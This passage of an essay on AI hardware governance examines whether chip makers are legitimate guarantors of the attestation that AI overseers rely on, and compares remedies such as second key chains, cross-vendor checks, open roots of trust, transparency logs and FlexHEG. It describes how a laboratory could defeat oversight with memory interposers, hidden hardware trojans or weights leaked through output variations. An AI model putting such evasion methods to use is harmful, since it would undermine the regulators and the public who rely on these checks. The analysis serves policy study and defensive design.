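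If Intel vouches for one imaginary server in a cluster of 2,500, that server is 0.04% of the cluster, and the overseer's overall picture is almost as accurate as before. No customer has lost any data, so nobody complains. But Intel could do the same for ten servers or two thousand, and nothing outside the company sets the limit. One false server is a trivial error, but it raises the worry about Intel's power as strongly as two thousand would.

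The natural reply is that no sane company would abuse its position as guarantor. Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on confidential computing at Google, has made this argument about cloud providers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes her as writing that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". The argument applies at least as well to chip makers, which sell to nearly everyone.

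A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is. Let L be what the company would lose if the forgery became public, and d the probability that it does. Forging pays only if the gain is more than d × L. If k people know about it, and each independently has a probability w of talking, then

d = 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

If ten people know about a forgery, each has a 2% chance of talking, and exposure would cost the company $100 billion, then the chance of exposure, d, is about 18%, and the forgery would have to bring in more than $18 billion to be worthwhile. With only three people, d is about 6%, and the forgery would still have to bring in nearly $6 billion. These inputs are invented, but even with generous changes to them, forgery for money would look like a very bad deal.

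The argument is weaker against a government. Glaze, writing as deeglaze in *Move fast, make shit*, says attacking one's customers makes no business sense "unless compelled at gunpoint". A government that orders a forgery can threaten employees with prison and protect the company from some of the consequences, so both w and L fall. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also warns that her argument assumes a particular legal and business environment and may not carry over to another country.

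The loss L also falls on the company, so it does not deter a bribed engineer or an intruder who gets into the system that issues certificates.

The fear of whistleblowers also does little to deter a vendor that merely lets a finding become false. A company needs no conspiracy to delay announcing a flaw or to decide that an attack is outside its threat model. It can give ordinary reasons for either choice and will not be ruined. This is the more likely way for a chip maker to mislead an overseer.

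Glaze suggests ways for cloud providers to make compelled attacks visible, and chip makers could adopt some of them. A provider can sign its software, so that a special build for one target stands out, and publish each new version a couple of weeks before using it, so that researchers can compare it with the old one. These practices would raise d. But they apply to software, which researchers can take apart, and not to a certificate issued for a chip that doesn't exist.

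### Makers of instruments

Police measure drivers' breath with machines made by private companies, and nobody thinks those companies govern drivers. Intel seems to be in a similar position. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2004) defines governance as authoritative rule-making in which people expect obedience and anticipate penalties for disobedience, and Intel gives laboratories no orders.

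The breathalyser is a good comparison because many people besides its manufacturer control it. In New Jersey, experts for both sides examined the source code of Dräger's Alcotest breathalyser before the state's Supreme Court accepted its results, with conditions, in 2008. In 2018, after prosecutors accused a police sergeant of skipping a thermometer check during calibration, the court excluded results that affected more than 20,000 people. The state chooses the machine, the police calibrate it, and a driver can challenge the reading in court, while Dräger takes no part in the reading after the sale.

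A chip maker stays involved in attestation after it sells the chip. It certifies the key behind each report, supplies the only firmware the chip will run, and changes which versions count as trusted. Dräger, which makes breathalyzers, would have similar control if it held the only reference sample for calibration and could declare from Germany that last year's machines no longer gave valid readings.

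The vendor's status list can also become very like a rule. Suppose a regulator writes into an AI licence that every report must show "UpToDate". The day Intel downgrades an old version then becomes a legal deadline for every licensed laboratory with Intel processors. This arrangement has a rule, an expectation that laboratories will obey it, and a penalty if they do not, which is all that Grant and Keohane's definition requires. Intel sets the date and the regulator imposes the penalty. In Green's terms, entrepreneurial authority has become delegated authority, although nobody decided that Intel was the right body to set legal deadlines.

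Power can be objectionable even when a government doesn't hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Roman republicans had separate words for domination by the state (*imperium*) and by private parties (*dominium*). When a regulator fines a laboratory on the basis of a chip maker's certificate, the chip maker exercises private power through the state.

An overseer can make the vendor's role closer to that of an instrument maker by setting its own minimum versions and keeping the original attestation reports for others to check. But it can't do this completely as long as the vendor alone decides which keys belong to real chips.

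### Good results

Perhaps none of this matters if the technology works, since the public wants the overseer to catch dangerous training and may not care who signed the certificates. Esty (2006) includes results-based legitimacy among the six kinds he discusses in a law review article on governance above the level of the state. Buchanan and Keohane also count benefits, and hold that an institution's standing suffers if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. But they insist that an institution that meets their standard has the right to rule, and is not merely beneficial.

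A private guarantor might certify chips for fifty years without one false certificate only because its owners are scrupulous, with no one checking them. Pettit, as Bookforum retells it, illustrates this kind of relationship with the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora Helmer's husband dotes on her and gives in to her whims, but society lets him stop at any moment, so on Pettit's view she is not free. Laboratories and governments would likewise depend on the good character of the guarantor's owners, who could be replaced overnight.

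A sceptic might answer that if the guarantor really never errs, every laboratory it helps to convict is guilty and has lost nothing by being unable to argue. This has some force, but nobody could know that the guarantor never errs without being able to check it, and a guarantor that others can check is no longer unchecked. From the outside, a perfect record that nobody can examine looks the same as one that hides a single fraud. If everybody somehow knew that the record was perfect, the remaining complaint would be that nobody had authorised the guarantor, which seems minor.

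Suppose instead that a democratic government buys Intel and runs it as a public agency without changing the chips. The agency is subject to a freedom of information law, and its minister answers to parliament. Citizens of that country would gain a good deal of control, but a dishonest laboratory could still cheat by using an interposer that costs $159 in parts to produce false measurements. A rival government would be worse off, because the guarantor would now belong to the state it suspects.

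| | Reports are reliable | Reports are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| The public authorises and checks the guarantor | What an overseer would want | The state-owned guarantor with today's flaws |
| Nobody checks the guarantor | The private guarantor that never errs | Close to the present position, at least where the laboratory owns the machines |

The complaint that a guarantor is unelected is separate from the complaint that it is unreliable. Intel would still lack public authorisation if it improved its memory encryption, and winning a public vote would not protect its chips from an interposer attack. The complaints are related, though, because a lack of checks on the guarantor makes it hard to tell how reliable it is.

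"Unelected" is also an imprecise word for the complaint. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that keeping some decisions away from elected politicians can be compatible with democracy, and even necessary for sensible public deliberation. Most countries do not elect their judges. Citizens can fairly demand that someone accountable appoint the decision-maker and that others be able to challenge the decisions.

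Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, makes a deeper objection to Pettit's approach. If citizens are powerful enough to resist their government, they are also powerful enough to dominate any individual citizen, so no arrangement frees everyone from unchecked power. Similarly, an agency strong enough to discipline Intel would itself need a check, and so would whoever checked the agency. This regress resembles the chain of certificates, which has to end at a key that nobody verifies.

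Simpson's objection counts against demanding that oversight contain no unchecked power, but not against preferring less of it. The three tests can therefore be used to compare guarantors. A guarantor whose misconduct would probably come to light within a year has a better claim to legitimacy than one whose misconduct would probably never be discovered.

### An elected body in charge

A legislature could largely settle the question of authorisation, at least in its own country, by naming approved chip makers, imposing duties on them and appointing an agency to inspect them. Green found that states have delegated authority to private bodies in environmental treaties since the 1940s, on a small scale and under careful control. They tend to do so when the powerful states agree and a strong institution can screen and monitor the private agents. The secretariat of the UN climate convention could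 monitor the private monitors of carbon offsets, but attestation has no such body yet.

Even a legislature willing to authorise a private guarantor would have few to choose from. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that NVIDIA essentially controls the design of advanced AI chips and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, controls their production, so any hardware-based scheme depends on the cooperation of very few firms. If a legislature can approve only the companies already in every data centre, its approval mostly confirms an existing arrangement.

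The public would also have little control. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a chain of delegation usually connects citizens to officials in a modern state, but that at some point the popular will has only a nominal effect. Here the chain would run from voters to the legislature, the agency, the verifier and finally the engineers at Intel who decide what counts as up to date, and who would probably never hear of the voters' concerns.

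The agency would need information as well as authority. Buchanan and Keohane borrow an example from the economics of used cars, in which a buyer should suspect a fault if the seller will not let a mechanic examine the car. They argue that an institution that keeps withholding the information outsiders need should likewise be presumed illegitimate. NVIDIA encrypts part of its firmware, and outsiders cannot rebuild Intel's TDX module. This secrecy is weaker grounds for suspicion than the seller's refusal, because chip makers also hide things from attackers. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that open firmware, published documentation and outside audits all cost money while their returns are unclear, which may also discourage companies from being open.

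Academic researchers supply some of the information that the companies do not disclose. Buchanan and Keohane describe a "productive uncertainty" that restrains insiders when many outsiders each hold pieces of information and might put them together. Because so many researchers try to break their products, the chip makers do better on this part of the accountability test than their own disclosures suggest. But the researchers study products they can buy, and they have no way to examine the office where Intel issues certificates.

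Finally, a legislature has limited power over foreign companies. The European Union can set conditions for selling chips in Europe, but it cannot send inspectors into an American company's premises on its own authority.

The vendors could make their role more legitimate by borrowing procedures from administrative law, as Galperin (2024) recommends for private rule-makers. Before downgrading a version, Intel could publish the proposed date, invite comments from overseers as well as customers, and give reasons for its decision. Galperin does not think this would be enough, because relying on private rules also weakens people's engagement in democratic politics. For a technical question such as a firmware deadline, that seems a smaller problem than overseers not being heard at all.

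### How browsers drop a certificate authority

The web has relied on private guarantors for about thirty years. Certificate authorities are mostly companies, and nobody elects them. Their promises are also narrow. As Glaze notes, website owners pay an authority to confirm that they control a domain name, which doesn't cover what they do with visitors' data. Yet two well-known failures show that private guarantors can be held to account.

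In June 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that auditors had approved, and in July issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of apparently several hundred thousand people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in within weeks but did not warn the public. The public found out in late August, when an Iranian user reported that Google's Chrome browser was showing him a warning about Gmail. The warning appeared because DigiNotar was not on Chrome's built-in list of authorities that could certify Google's own sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's root within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

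Discovery of the intrusion ruined DigiNotar, as the whistleblower argument predicts. But the prospect of ruin had not deterred the intruder, and it may have encouraged the guarantor to keep quiet.

The response included Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can add certificates but nobody can delete them. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Staff at Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it during testing. Google and outside researchers later found many more improper certificates, and in 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec disputed the scale of the problem and sold its certificate business. Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

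| | Web certificate authority | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Browser makers and the authorities, in published rules | Mainly the chip maker, in its threat model |
| How a false certificate comes to light | A domain's owner sees it in a public log | Nobody outside has a comparable list of real chips |
| Who can remove the root | A handful of browser makers | Any verifier, for its own checks |
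| What a customer does after removal | Gets a certificate from another authority, often the same day | Buys other hardware |

An overseer could remove Intel's root from its verifier by deleting one file, but removing a chip maker's root would make its chips unusable for attestation. If the overseer removed NVIDIA's root, the laboratory with 20,000 declared GPUs would have to replace them. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would cost $600 million, even if another maker could supply that many. The overseer would also lose its view of that cluster and most others until the replacements arrived. Everyone involved, including NVIDIA, would know this, so the threat to drop NVIDIA is barely credible. Removing the certificate authority Symantec took more than a year, even though its customers could easily switch to one of dozens of others.

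Public logs would also help less with chips than with websites. Google recognised the false certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered. If a certificate is for an imaginary processor, there is no owner to notice it, and if a laboratory is cheating with a real processor's identity, the owner is taking part in the fraud. Someone with an independent count of chips, perhaps the factory that made them, would have to compare that count with the log.

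Browser makers are private too, and Google had announced its own certificate authority two months before it proposed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, discussed the case on a public mailing list where Symantec could reply, and came to a similar conclusion. The web therefore does badly on authorisation but much better on accountability and contest. Many people would call the result acceptable, which suggests that a chip maker could earn a fair amount of legitimacy without being elected, if someone could stop relying on it without serious harm.

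### Stakes in the laboratories

Chip makers have large commercial interests in the laboratories that an overseer would check, whereas Symantec, as a certificate authority, had no particular reason to care which websites succeeded.

NVIDIA sells to almost all of the AI developers being overseen, and in late 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic. AMD instead gave a customer a stake in itself. In October 2025, it granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, in stages as OpenAI bought AMD's chips. These were announced maximums, and the final amounts may differ. NVIDIA also agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, so the two firms whose signatures the auditor combines when checking one server are not entirely separate.

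NVIDIA has invested in OpenAI, so a finding that stopped OpenAI from training its next model would reduce both NVIDIA's future sales and the value of its investment. A chip maker could also favour the laboratories it has invested in, for instance by giving them early notice of a flaw or certifying their new machines sooner. No public evidence shows that any chip maker has done this.

Governments also have a financial interest. Gomes describes a legally contested arrangement from August 2025 under which NVIDIA and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. The government would then earn money from the sales of the companies it relies on for verification.

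Other fields treat such interests as disqualifying. An accounting firm, for example, may not own shares in a company it audits. Esty puts conflict-of-interest rules first in his list of tools for governance above the state, ahead of inspections and audits. Green notes that the bond-rating industry was one of the private authorities scholars scrutinised after the financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which is roughly the position of a laboratory that buys its chips from its guarantor.

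A chip maker can fairly say that it certifies only that a chip is genuine and leaves the judgement of the laboratory to others, and that its reputation with thousands of customers is worth more to it than its stake in any one of them. Both points reduce the concern about conflicts of interest, but a certificate can decide an audit, and outsiders cannot see how a company weighs its interests. Disclosing holdings in overseen laboratories would be a very small burden for chip makers, and listed companies already publish their largest holdings.

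### An audit, a licence and a treaty

The standard that a guarantor has to meet should depend on who must live with its mistakes.

| | Who is bound | Did they agree to the guarantor? | What a false finding can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit | The laboratory and the auditor | Yes, by contract | Mislead people who rely on the score |
| Licence | Every laboratory in the country | Only through their legislature | Close a business, or let a dangerous model go ahead |
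| Treaty | States and the laboratories under them | Some had little choice | Cause a treaty to collapse, or hide a breach |

In a voluntary audit, the laboratory and the auditor choose the chip maker together, and either can walk away. Their agreement authorises the chip maker to act as guarantor, much as two companies agree on an arbitrator, and the auditor can state in its report that the result depends on that chip maker. People who later read the score were not part of the agreement. They need to know whose signature supports the score, but they do not need a right of appeal against a chip maker such as Intel.

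A licence is different because a laboratory cannot decline it and stay in business. A regulator that relies on attestation should therefore act under a statute and be subject to court review. It should also treat the chip maker's verdict as evidence that the laboratory can rebut. If Intel's service wrongly refuses a certificate, the laboratory should be able to keep its licence by other means, such as an inspection. The New Jersey courts gave drivers roughly this level of protection, and there seems to be little reason to give an AI company less.

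A treaty raises the standard again, because one party's government may have power over the guarantor and the parties share no court that can compel the guarantor to produce records. Buchanan and Keohane hold that the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights is normally necessary for legitimacy, but not sufficient. A weak state may join the World Trade Organization because staying out would be ruinous, and it might similarly accept American attestation to keep its access to chips. They also deny that an undemocratic government's consent can confer legitimacy. On that view, China's agreement would add nothing to the legitimacy of an AI treaty, although without it the treaty would achieve very little.

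Buchanan and Keohane would, however, be more forgiving of a treaty than of an audit, because they write that what we expect of an institution should depend on how valuable its benefits are and how bad the alternatives. An auditor who distrusts Intel can often test the model in some other way. Two rival states may have no other way to check each other's laboratories between inspections, and the alternative may be an unrestrained race. They might reasonably accept a guarantor that fails some of the tests, provided it also has the resources and the will to correct its failings. Intel and AMD have the resources, but a treaty body would struggle to show that they have the will as long as they keep physical attacks outside their threat models and plan no repair.

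## Ways to depend less on one manufacturer

An overseer that doubts whether Intel or AMD will repair their products can try to depend on them less. It could hold one of the keys itself, compare chips from rival makers, insist on designs and records that outsiders can inspect, or collect evidence that no chip has signed. Each option removes part of the dependence, but most make the overseer depend on something else.

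### A second key that the regulator controls

The cheapest option is to add another certificate chain beside the chip maker's. In October 2025 the CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, described a way to do this with the Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) already in many servers.

When the owner sets up a server, its TPM generates a signing key and keeps the private half. The owner sends the public half to a certification authority of its choice, which issues a certificate. In AI oversight, the regulator could run this authority. Each protected virtual machine also gets a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip and runs in the most heavily protected part of the virtual machine. The physical TPM and the authority certify the virtual TPM's key. The virtual TPM then measures the software as it loads and signs a report, which gives the auditor the chain

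regulator's authority → server's TPM → virtual TPM → report

The auditor checks this report together with the usual one from Intel or AMD, and accepts the result only if both pass.

Intel could then no longer fake a server by itself. If it issued a certificate for a processor that did not exist, the regulator would have no record of a matching TPM. If Intel stopped issuing certificates, the regulator's chain would still work, but nobody would vouch for the hardware that protects the virtual TPM.

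The weak point is that the virtual TPM relies on Intel's or AMD's hardware to encrypt the memory it runs in. A laboratory that can rewrite that memory with an interposer could presumably rewrite the virtual TPM's records too. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, say that virtual TPMs are also generally less robust than physical ones, partly because the hypervisor helps to manage them. The hypervisor also passes on the request for the virtual TPM's certificate. Unless the chip maker's report covers the key in that certificate, a laboratory that controls the hypervisor could use its physical TPM to certify a key of the laboratory's own instead.

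Who holds the second key also matters. Azure's protected virtual machines already have a virtual TPM with a second chain, but Microsoft controls it, so that chain helps an overseer only if the overseer trusts Microsoft more than Intel.

The method is in production on processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. Support for AMD and Intel was still under development when the CNCF described it. TPMs are standard and inexpensive, so the main cost to a regulator would be running a reliable certification authority.

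### Two chip makers checking each other

The auditor could also run the same safety test on an Intel server and an AMD server and accept the score only if the two agree. Suppose each maker's assurance has a 5% chance of being false. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are false is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

which is twenty times better than relying on one maker. But some causes could defeat both makers at once. If there is a 2% chance of such a shared cause, the figure becomes

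0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%

| Makers that have to agree | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

A third maker hardly helps, because the total can never fall below the 2% for the shared cause.

Memory interposers can defeat attestation on both Intel and AMD chips, as Battering RAM showed. A laboratory that can open its Intel servers to install one can also open its AMD servers.

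American law is another shared cause, at least from Beijing's point of view, because Washington has power over both Intel and AMD. Pairing an Intel server with a Hygon one would remove that cause, because the two companies answer to different governments.

When an auditor gets Intel and NVIDIA reports from a single GPU server, each maker vouches for a different part of the machine, so the auditor needs both to be right. If each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. Using two makers reduces the risk only if each does the whole job and someone compares the results.

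Comparing results from different makers' chips is difficult because the chips round numbers differently, so an honest model can give slightly different answers on each. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that a model's answers can already match bit for bit, but only with the same hardware, software and batch size. The auditor would therefore have to allow some difference between makers, and a dishonest laboratory could try to hide a small change within that allowance. If the results differ by more, the auditor knows that something is wrong but not which machine is at fault.

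For a test that fits on one server, the auditor could do all this with equipment on sale today, although Schnabl and colleagues have only proposed it. For a large training run, the laboratory would need a second cluster from another maker, which would cost another $600 million for the 20,000 GPUs priced earlier.

### Every copy is another place to steal from

The second server also needs a copy of the model's weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that adding operators improves integrity but weakens secrecy. One honest machine is enough to expose a false result, because its answer will differ from the others, but a secret is lost if any machine leaks it.

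With the same 5% chance of failure for each machine, and no shared cause:

| Machines | False result goes unnoticed | Somebody can steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The regulator gets a more reliable score, and the developer bears the extra risk of theft. Repeating only 50 of the 500 questions on the second server would save computing time but would not reduce the risk of theft, because a model needs all its weights to answer even one question.

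Cryptographers have a partial solution called multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold a share of the secret and calculate the result together without any of them seeing the whole secret. A thief would then have to break into several machines. But the machines have to exchange a lot of data, which slows the calculation. The prototype audit was already slow and expensive, so the method is unlikely to be practical for large models soon.

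An auditor can freely use chips from several makers when nothing is secret. The guardrail program that Jin and colleagues tested is public, so any number of machines could run it. If the weights are secret, it is probably better to use one or two well-guarded machines and look for further evidence elsewhere.

Both machines could also stay in the developer's building. The developer already has the weights, so a leak would mainly expose the auditor's questions, which the auditor can replace after each test. But the developer would have physical access to both machines and could fake both results with interposers. The auditor has to decide whether a stolen model or a false score would be worse, which may depend on whether the model comes from a small start-up or could help design weapons.

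### Open designs and the chips made from them

Much of the chip makers' power comes from secrecy about how their roots of trust work. Two projects publish designs that anyone can read.

OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) calls it the first open-source silicon root of trust and reports that Chromebooks now contain a version made by Nuvoton. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Ships in Chromebooks*, Google also expected to install it in its data centres later in 2026. A second company, Rivos, announced in October 2025 that it had loaded keys into a root of trust based on another version of the design. An overseer that distrusted one manufacturer could in principle order the same design from another, which nobody can do with Intel's or NVIDIA's roots of trust.

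Fraunhofer AISEC, an outside research institute in Germany, has also evaluated finished OpenTitan chips together with the design teams. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several measures to harden the chip.

Caliptra is a circuit block that chip designers can build into their own processors, GPUs and storage devices, so it comes closer to the hardware that runs AI. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022 and publish its specification, hardware code and firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts it, announced version 2.1 in October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed Intel, which is not a founder, among the companies supplying speakers for sessions on Caliptra and a related project at an industry summit in October 2026.

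Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but its technical committee consists of the four founders and settles major issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). If each founder has one vote, any two, such as AMD and NVIDIA, can block a change. A regulator could read the whole design and suggest improvements but could not vote on them.

Microsoft says that newer versions of Caliptra allow a transfer of ownership, after which the chip's owner can endorse the code the chip runs. This could reduce the manufacturer's control over firmware. In AI oversight, the owner may be the laboratory under inspection, so the regulator would want to endorse the code in the laboratory's place, or at least be able to veto it.

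Even if a chip's design is open, the factory may not have followed it. Inspectors can take a finished chip apart and compare electron microscope images of it with the design, but this destroys the chip, so they can check only samples. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that some components with different functions look the same in such images, so a chip with the wrong component could pass inspection. They add that designers can avoid using these lookalikes. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the available methods in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and concluded that none is sufficient alone. They recommend layered checks by neutral authorities, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

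An open design also cannot show whether the factory kept a copy of the chip's secret key. Bellemare suggests deriving the key from tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips from the same production line. Each chip would regenerate its key when it starts, so the factory would never choose or store one, and physical probing would probably destroy the key. One research group has a four-year programme to build a signing chip of this kind, but a complete TEE on the same principles still needs a feasibility study. Even with such a chip, the manufacturer could certify a key it had made up.

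Finally, a root of trust is a small part of a processor. If Intel built Caliptra into a Xeon, outsiders could inspect how the chip measures and signs, but the memory encryption that the interposers defeated would still be Intel's own design.

### Publishing every key and every firmware version

A log like the web's Certificate Transparency would make it harder for a chip maker to treat one customer differently in secret. The chip maker would enter each chip's key and each firmware version. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. Changing any entry changes this final hash, which the log's operator signs and publishes. Proving that a given key is in a log of a million keys takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Anyone who keeps an old final hash can check that the current log still contains everything the old one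 did.

An overseer could then reject any report whose key or firmware was not in the log. Intel could still sign special firmware for one laboratory, but it would have to publish the measurement where researchers could see it and ask what the firmware was for.

To check for extra keys, the overseer could compare the log with the factory's own count of chips. If the factory reported making a million working processors of one model and the log listed 1,000,200, the overseer would have good reason to ask about the other 200. The log would have to list chips rather than certificates, because an AMD chip gets a new certificate whenever its firmware changes. This comparison would not catch a chip maker that used its stored copy of a real processor's key, since that key would already be listed.

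Nobody outside the chip makers has such a list of keys, and publishing one would reveal roughly how many chips each company sells. Google comes closest to a firmware log, since it signs the measurements of the firmware it publishes. But it withholds the source code, so outsiders could see that the firmware had changed but could not easily learn what the change did.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* identifies another gap. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, and these can contain code that the virtual machine's operating system runs. Google does not publish signed reference values for the tables, so approved firmware could start alongside code that appears on no list. Much of Google's work on firmware transparency came from Dionna Glaze, the engineer quoted earlier on whistleblowers, who left the company in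 2025. A regulator that wanted a firmware transparency log to last would have to require it by law.

### Chips built for joint inspection

The remedies so far adapt products that companies designed for other customers. Researchers have also proposed chips designed for oversight from the start, under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG).

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a guarantee processor that outsiders can audit and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. The processor monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules. If the aim is only to verify what a laboratory has done, the enclosure has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open many devices unnoticed. If the processor also has to prevent forbidden work, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can get at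 the secrets inside.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states could come to trust such a device. The states could review an existing open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, or design a new one together and justify each choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

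In another version of the two-maker arrangement, the makers would answer to rival governments, so no single government could force both to cheat. A country outside both blocs could rely on the device if it believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs inside each other, or having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make them strong. They advise against exchanging guarantee processors in the same way, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. China made a similar complaint about NVIDIA in 2025.

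The factory would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, a representative of each bloc on site, testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and random allocation of finished chips to customers. Inspectors would test about one device in a thousand in great detail. If an attacker slips n compromised devices into production, the chance that the inspectors test at least one of them is

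1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling would therefore work well against a laboratory that needed 5,000 compromised GPUs to train a forbidden model. It would do little against someone trying to steal a powerful model, because one compromised device may be enough to extract it, according to Aarne and Petrie. The figures also depend on inspectors recognising a compromised device when they test it, which the lookalike components make less certain.

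FlexHEG would replace reliance on a private vendor with reliance on an international body, its inspectors and the few factories able to make the chips. It would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use, which have no guarantee processor and which governments would have to register or retire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates FlexHEG as needing research and development, and notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through the guarantee processor would slow the chip. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative runs a laboratory for such designs and, according to its *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, expects to release a first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

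### Evidence that needs no vendor's key

Overseers can also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside. It hashes the contents of all the traffic and sends the overseer only the hashes, while the laboratory keeps the data. Later, the overseer picks some hashes at random and requires the laboratory to produce the matching data at a secure facility. Staff there could re-run the declared work and check that the output matches, without showing the data to the overseer.

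The design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Where the laboratory's equipment meets the overseer's, a passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre so that each side can see what the other's equipment sends but cannot change it. The gateway must also use random numbers to overwrite parts of each message that could carry hidden signals. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

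If a fraction f of the laboratory's records is false and the overseer checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Checking 3,200 records would have about a 96% chance of detecting a laboratory that falsified 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there was. The chance would drop to 27% if the laboratory falsified only 0.01%.

The gateway would make it hard to smuggle out a forbidden model, but it would not stop a laboratory from training one. A laboratory could still leak the model by hiding data in small variations in the model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Making the model's answers exactly reproducible would shrink this leak. Somebody would also have to guard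 the building against hidden cables and radio links. The team has not built the device, but expects a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses placing similar taps between the servers inside a data centre, which would reveal more about the calculations. Tapping the connections of individual chips would reveal even more but would be very difficult.

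Re-running the work raises the secrecy problem again, because the facility that does it needs the laboratory's data and sometimes its model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it "a tall order" to have a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. Cankaya and colleagues suggest re-running the work on the same type of hardware and using network taps to control what leaves the facility. NVIDIA's chips could then do the calculations without anyone relying on NVIDIA's signature.

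An overseer could use these checks to account for a cluster's time. A cluster of 20,000 GPUs has 43.2 million GPU-hours in 90 days. If the overseer can verify what 95% of them were for, 2.16 million remain unexplained, equal to 1,000 GPUs running nonstop for the whole period. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much computing a forbidden model would need, which tends to fall as training methods improve.

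Power records provide a cruder check that needs neither a chip maker's key nor the laboratory's data. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. An electricity company's meter could show that a supposedly idle building was using that much power, but not what it was using the power for.

In-person inspections are already possible, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposed scale of audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample hardware. The scale's designers think that level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

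Even imperfect evidence of this kind can reduce risk more than adding another chip maker. In the earlier calculation, a third maker reduced the risk from 2.2% to 2.0%. If the overseer instead keeps two makers and adds inspections that miss half of all cheating, but for reasons unrelated to the chips, the risk falls to 1.1%. Inspectors who open servers could also find the interposers, which would reduce the shared cause of failure that made the third maker nearly useless.

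### Who would have to pay and agree

| Remedy | Who would pay | Who could require it | Who would have to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's second key | Data-centre owners for the TPMs, the regulator for its authority | A regulator, as a licence condition | Owners and cloud providers |
| Agreement between makers | The auditor or the developer | A regulator or an audit contract | The developer, whose weights go onto more machines |
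| Open root of trust | Chip makers and large cloud companies, as now | Large buyers, including governments | Chip makers |
| Public logs | Chip makers | Governments and large buyers | Chip makers, which would reveal their sales volumes |
| FlexHEG | Governments at first, then buyers of AI chips | Treaty members, especially those with chip factories | Rival states, chip makers and laboratories |
| Gateways, re-runs, power records and inspections | The overseer, and laboratories for storing data | A regulator or a treaty | Laboratories and their governments |

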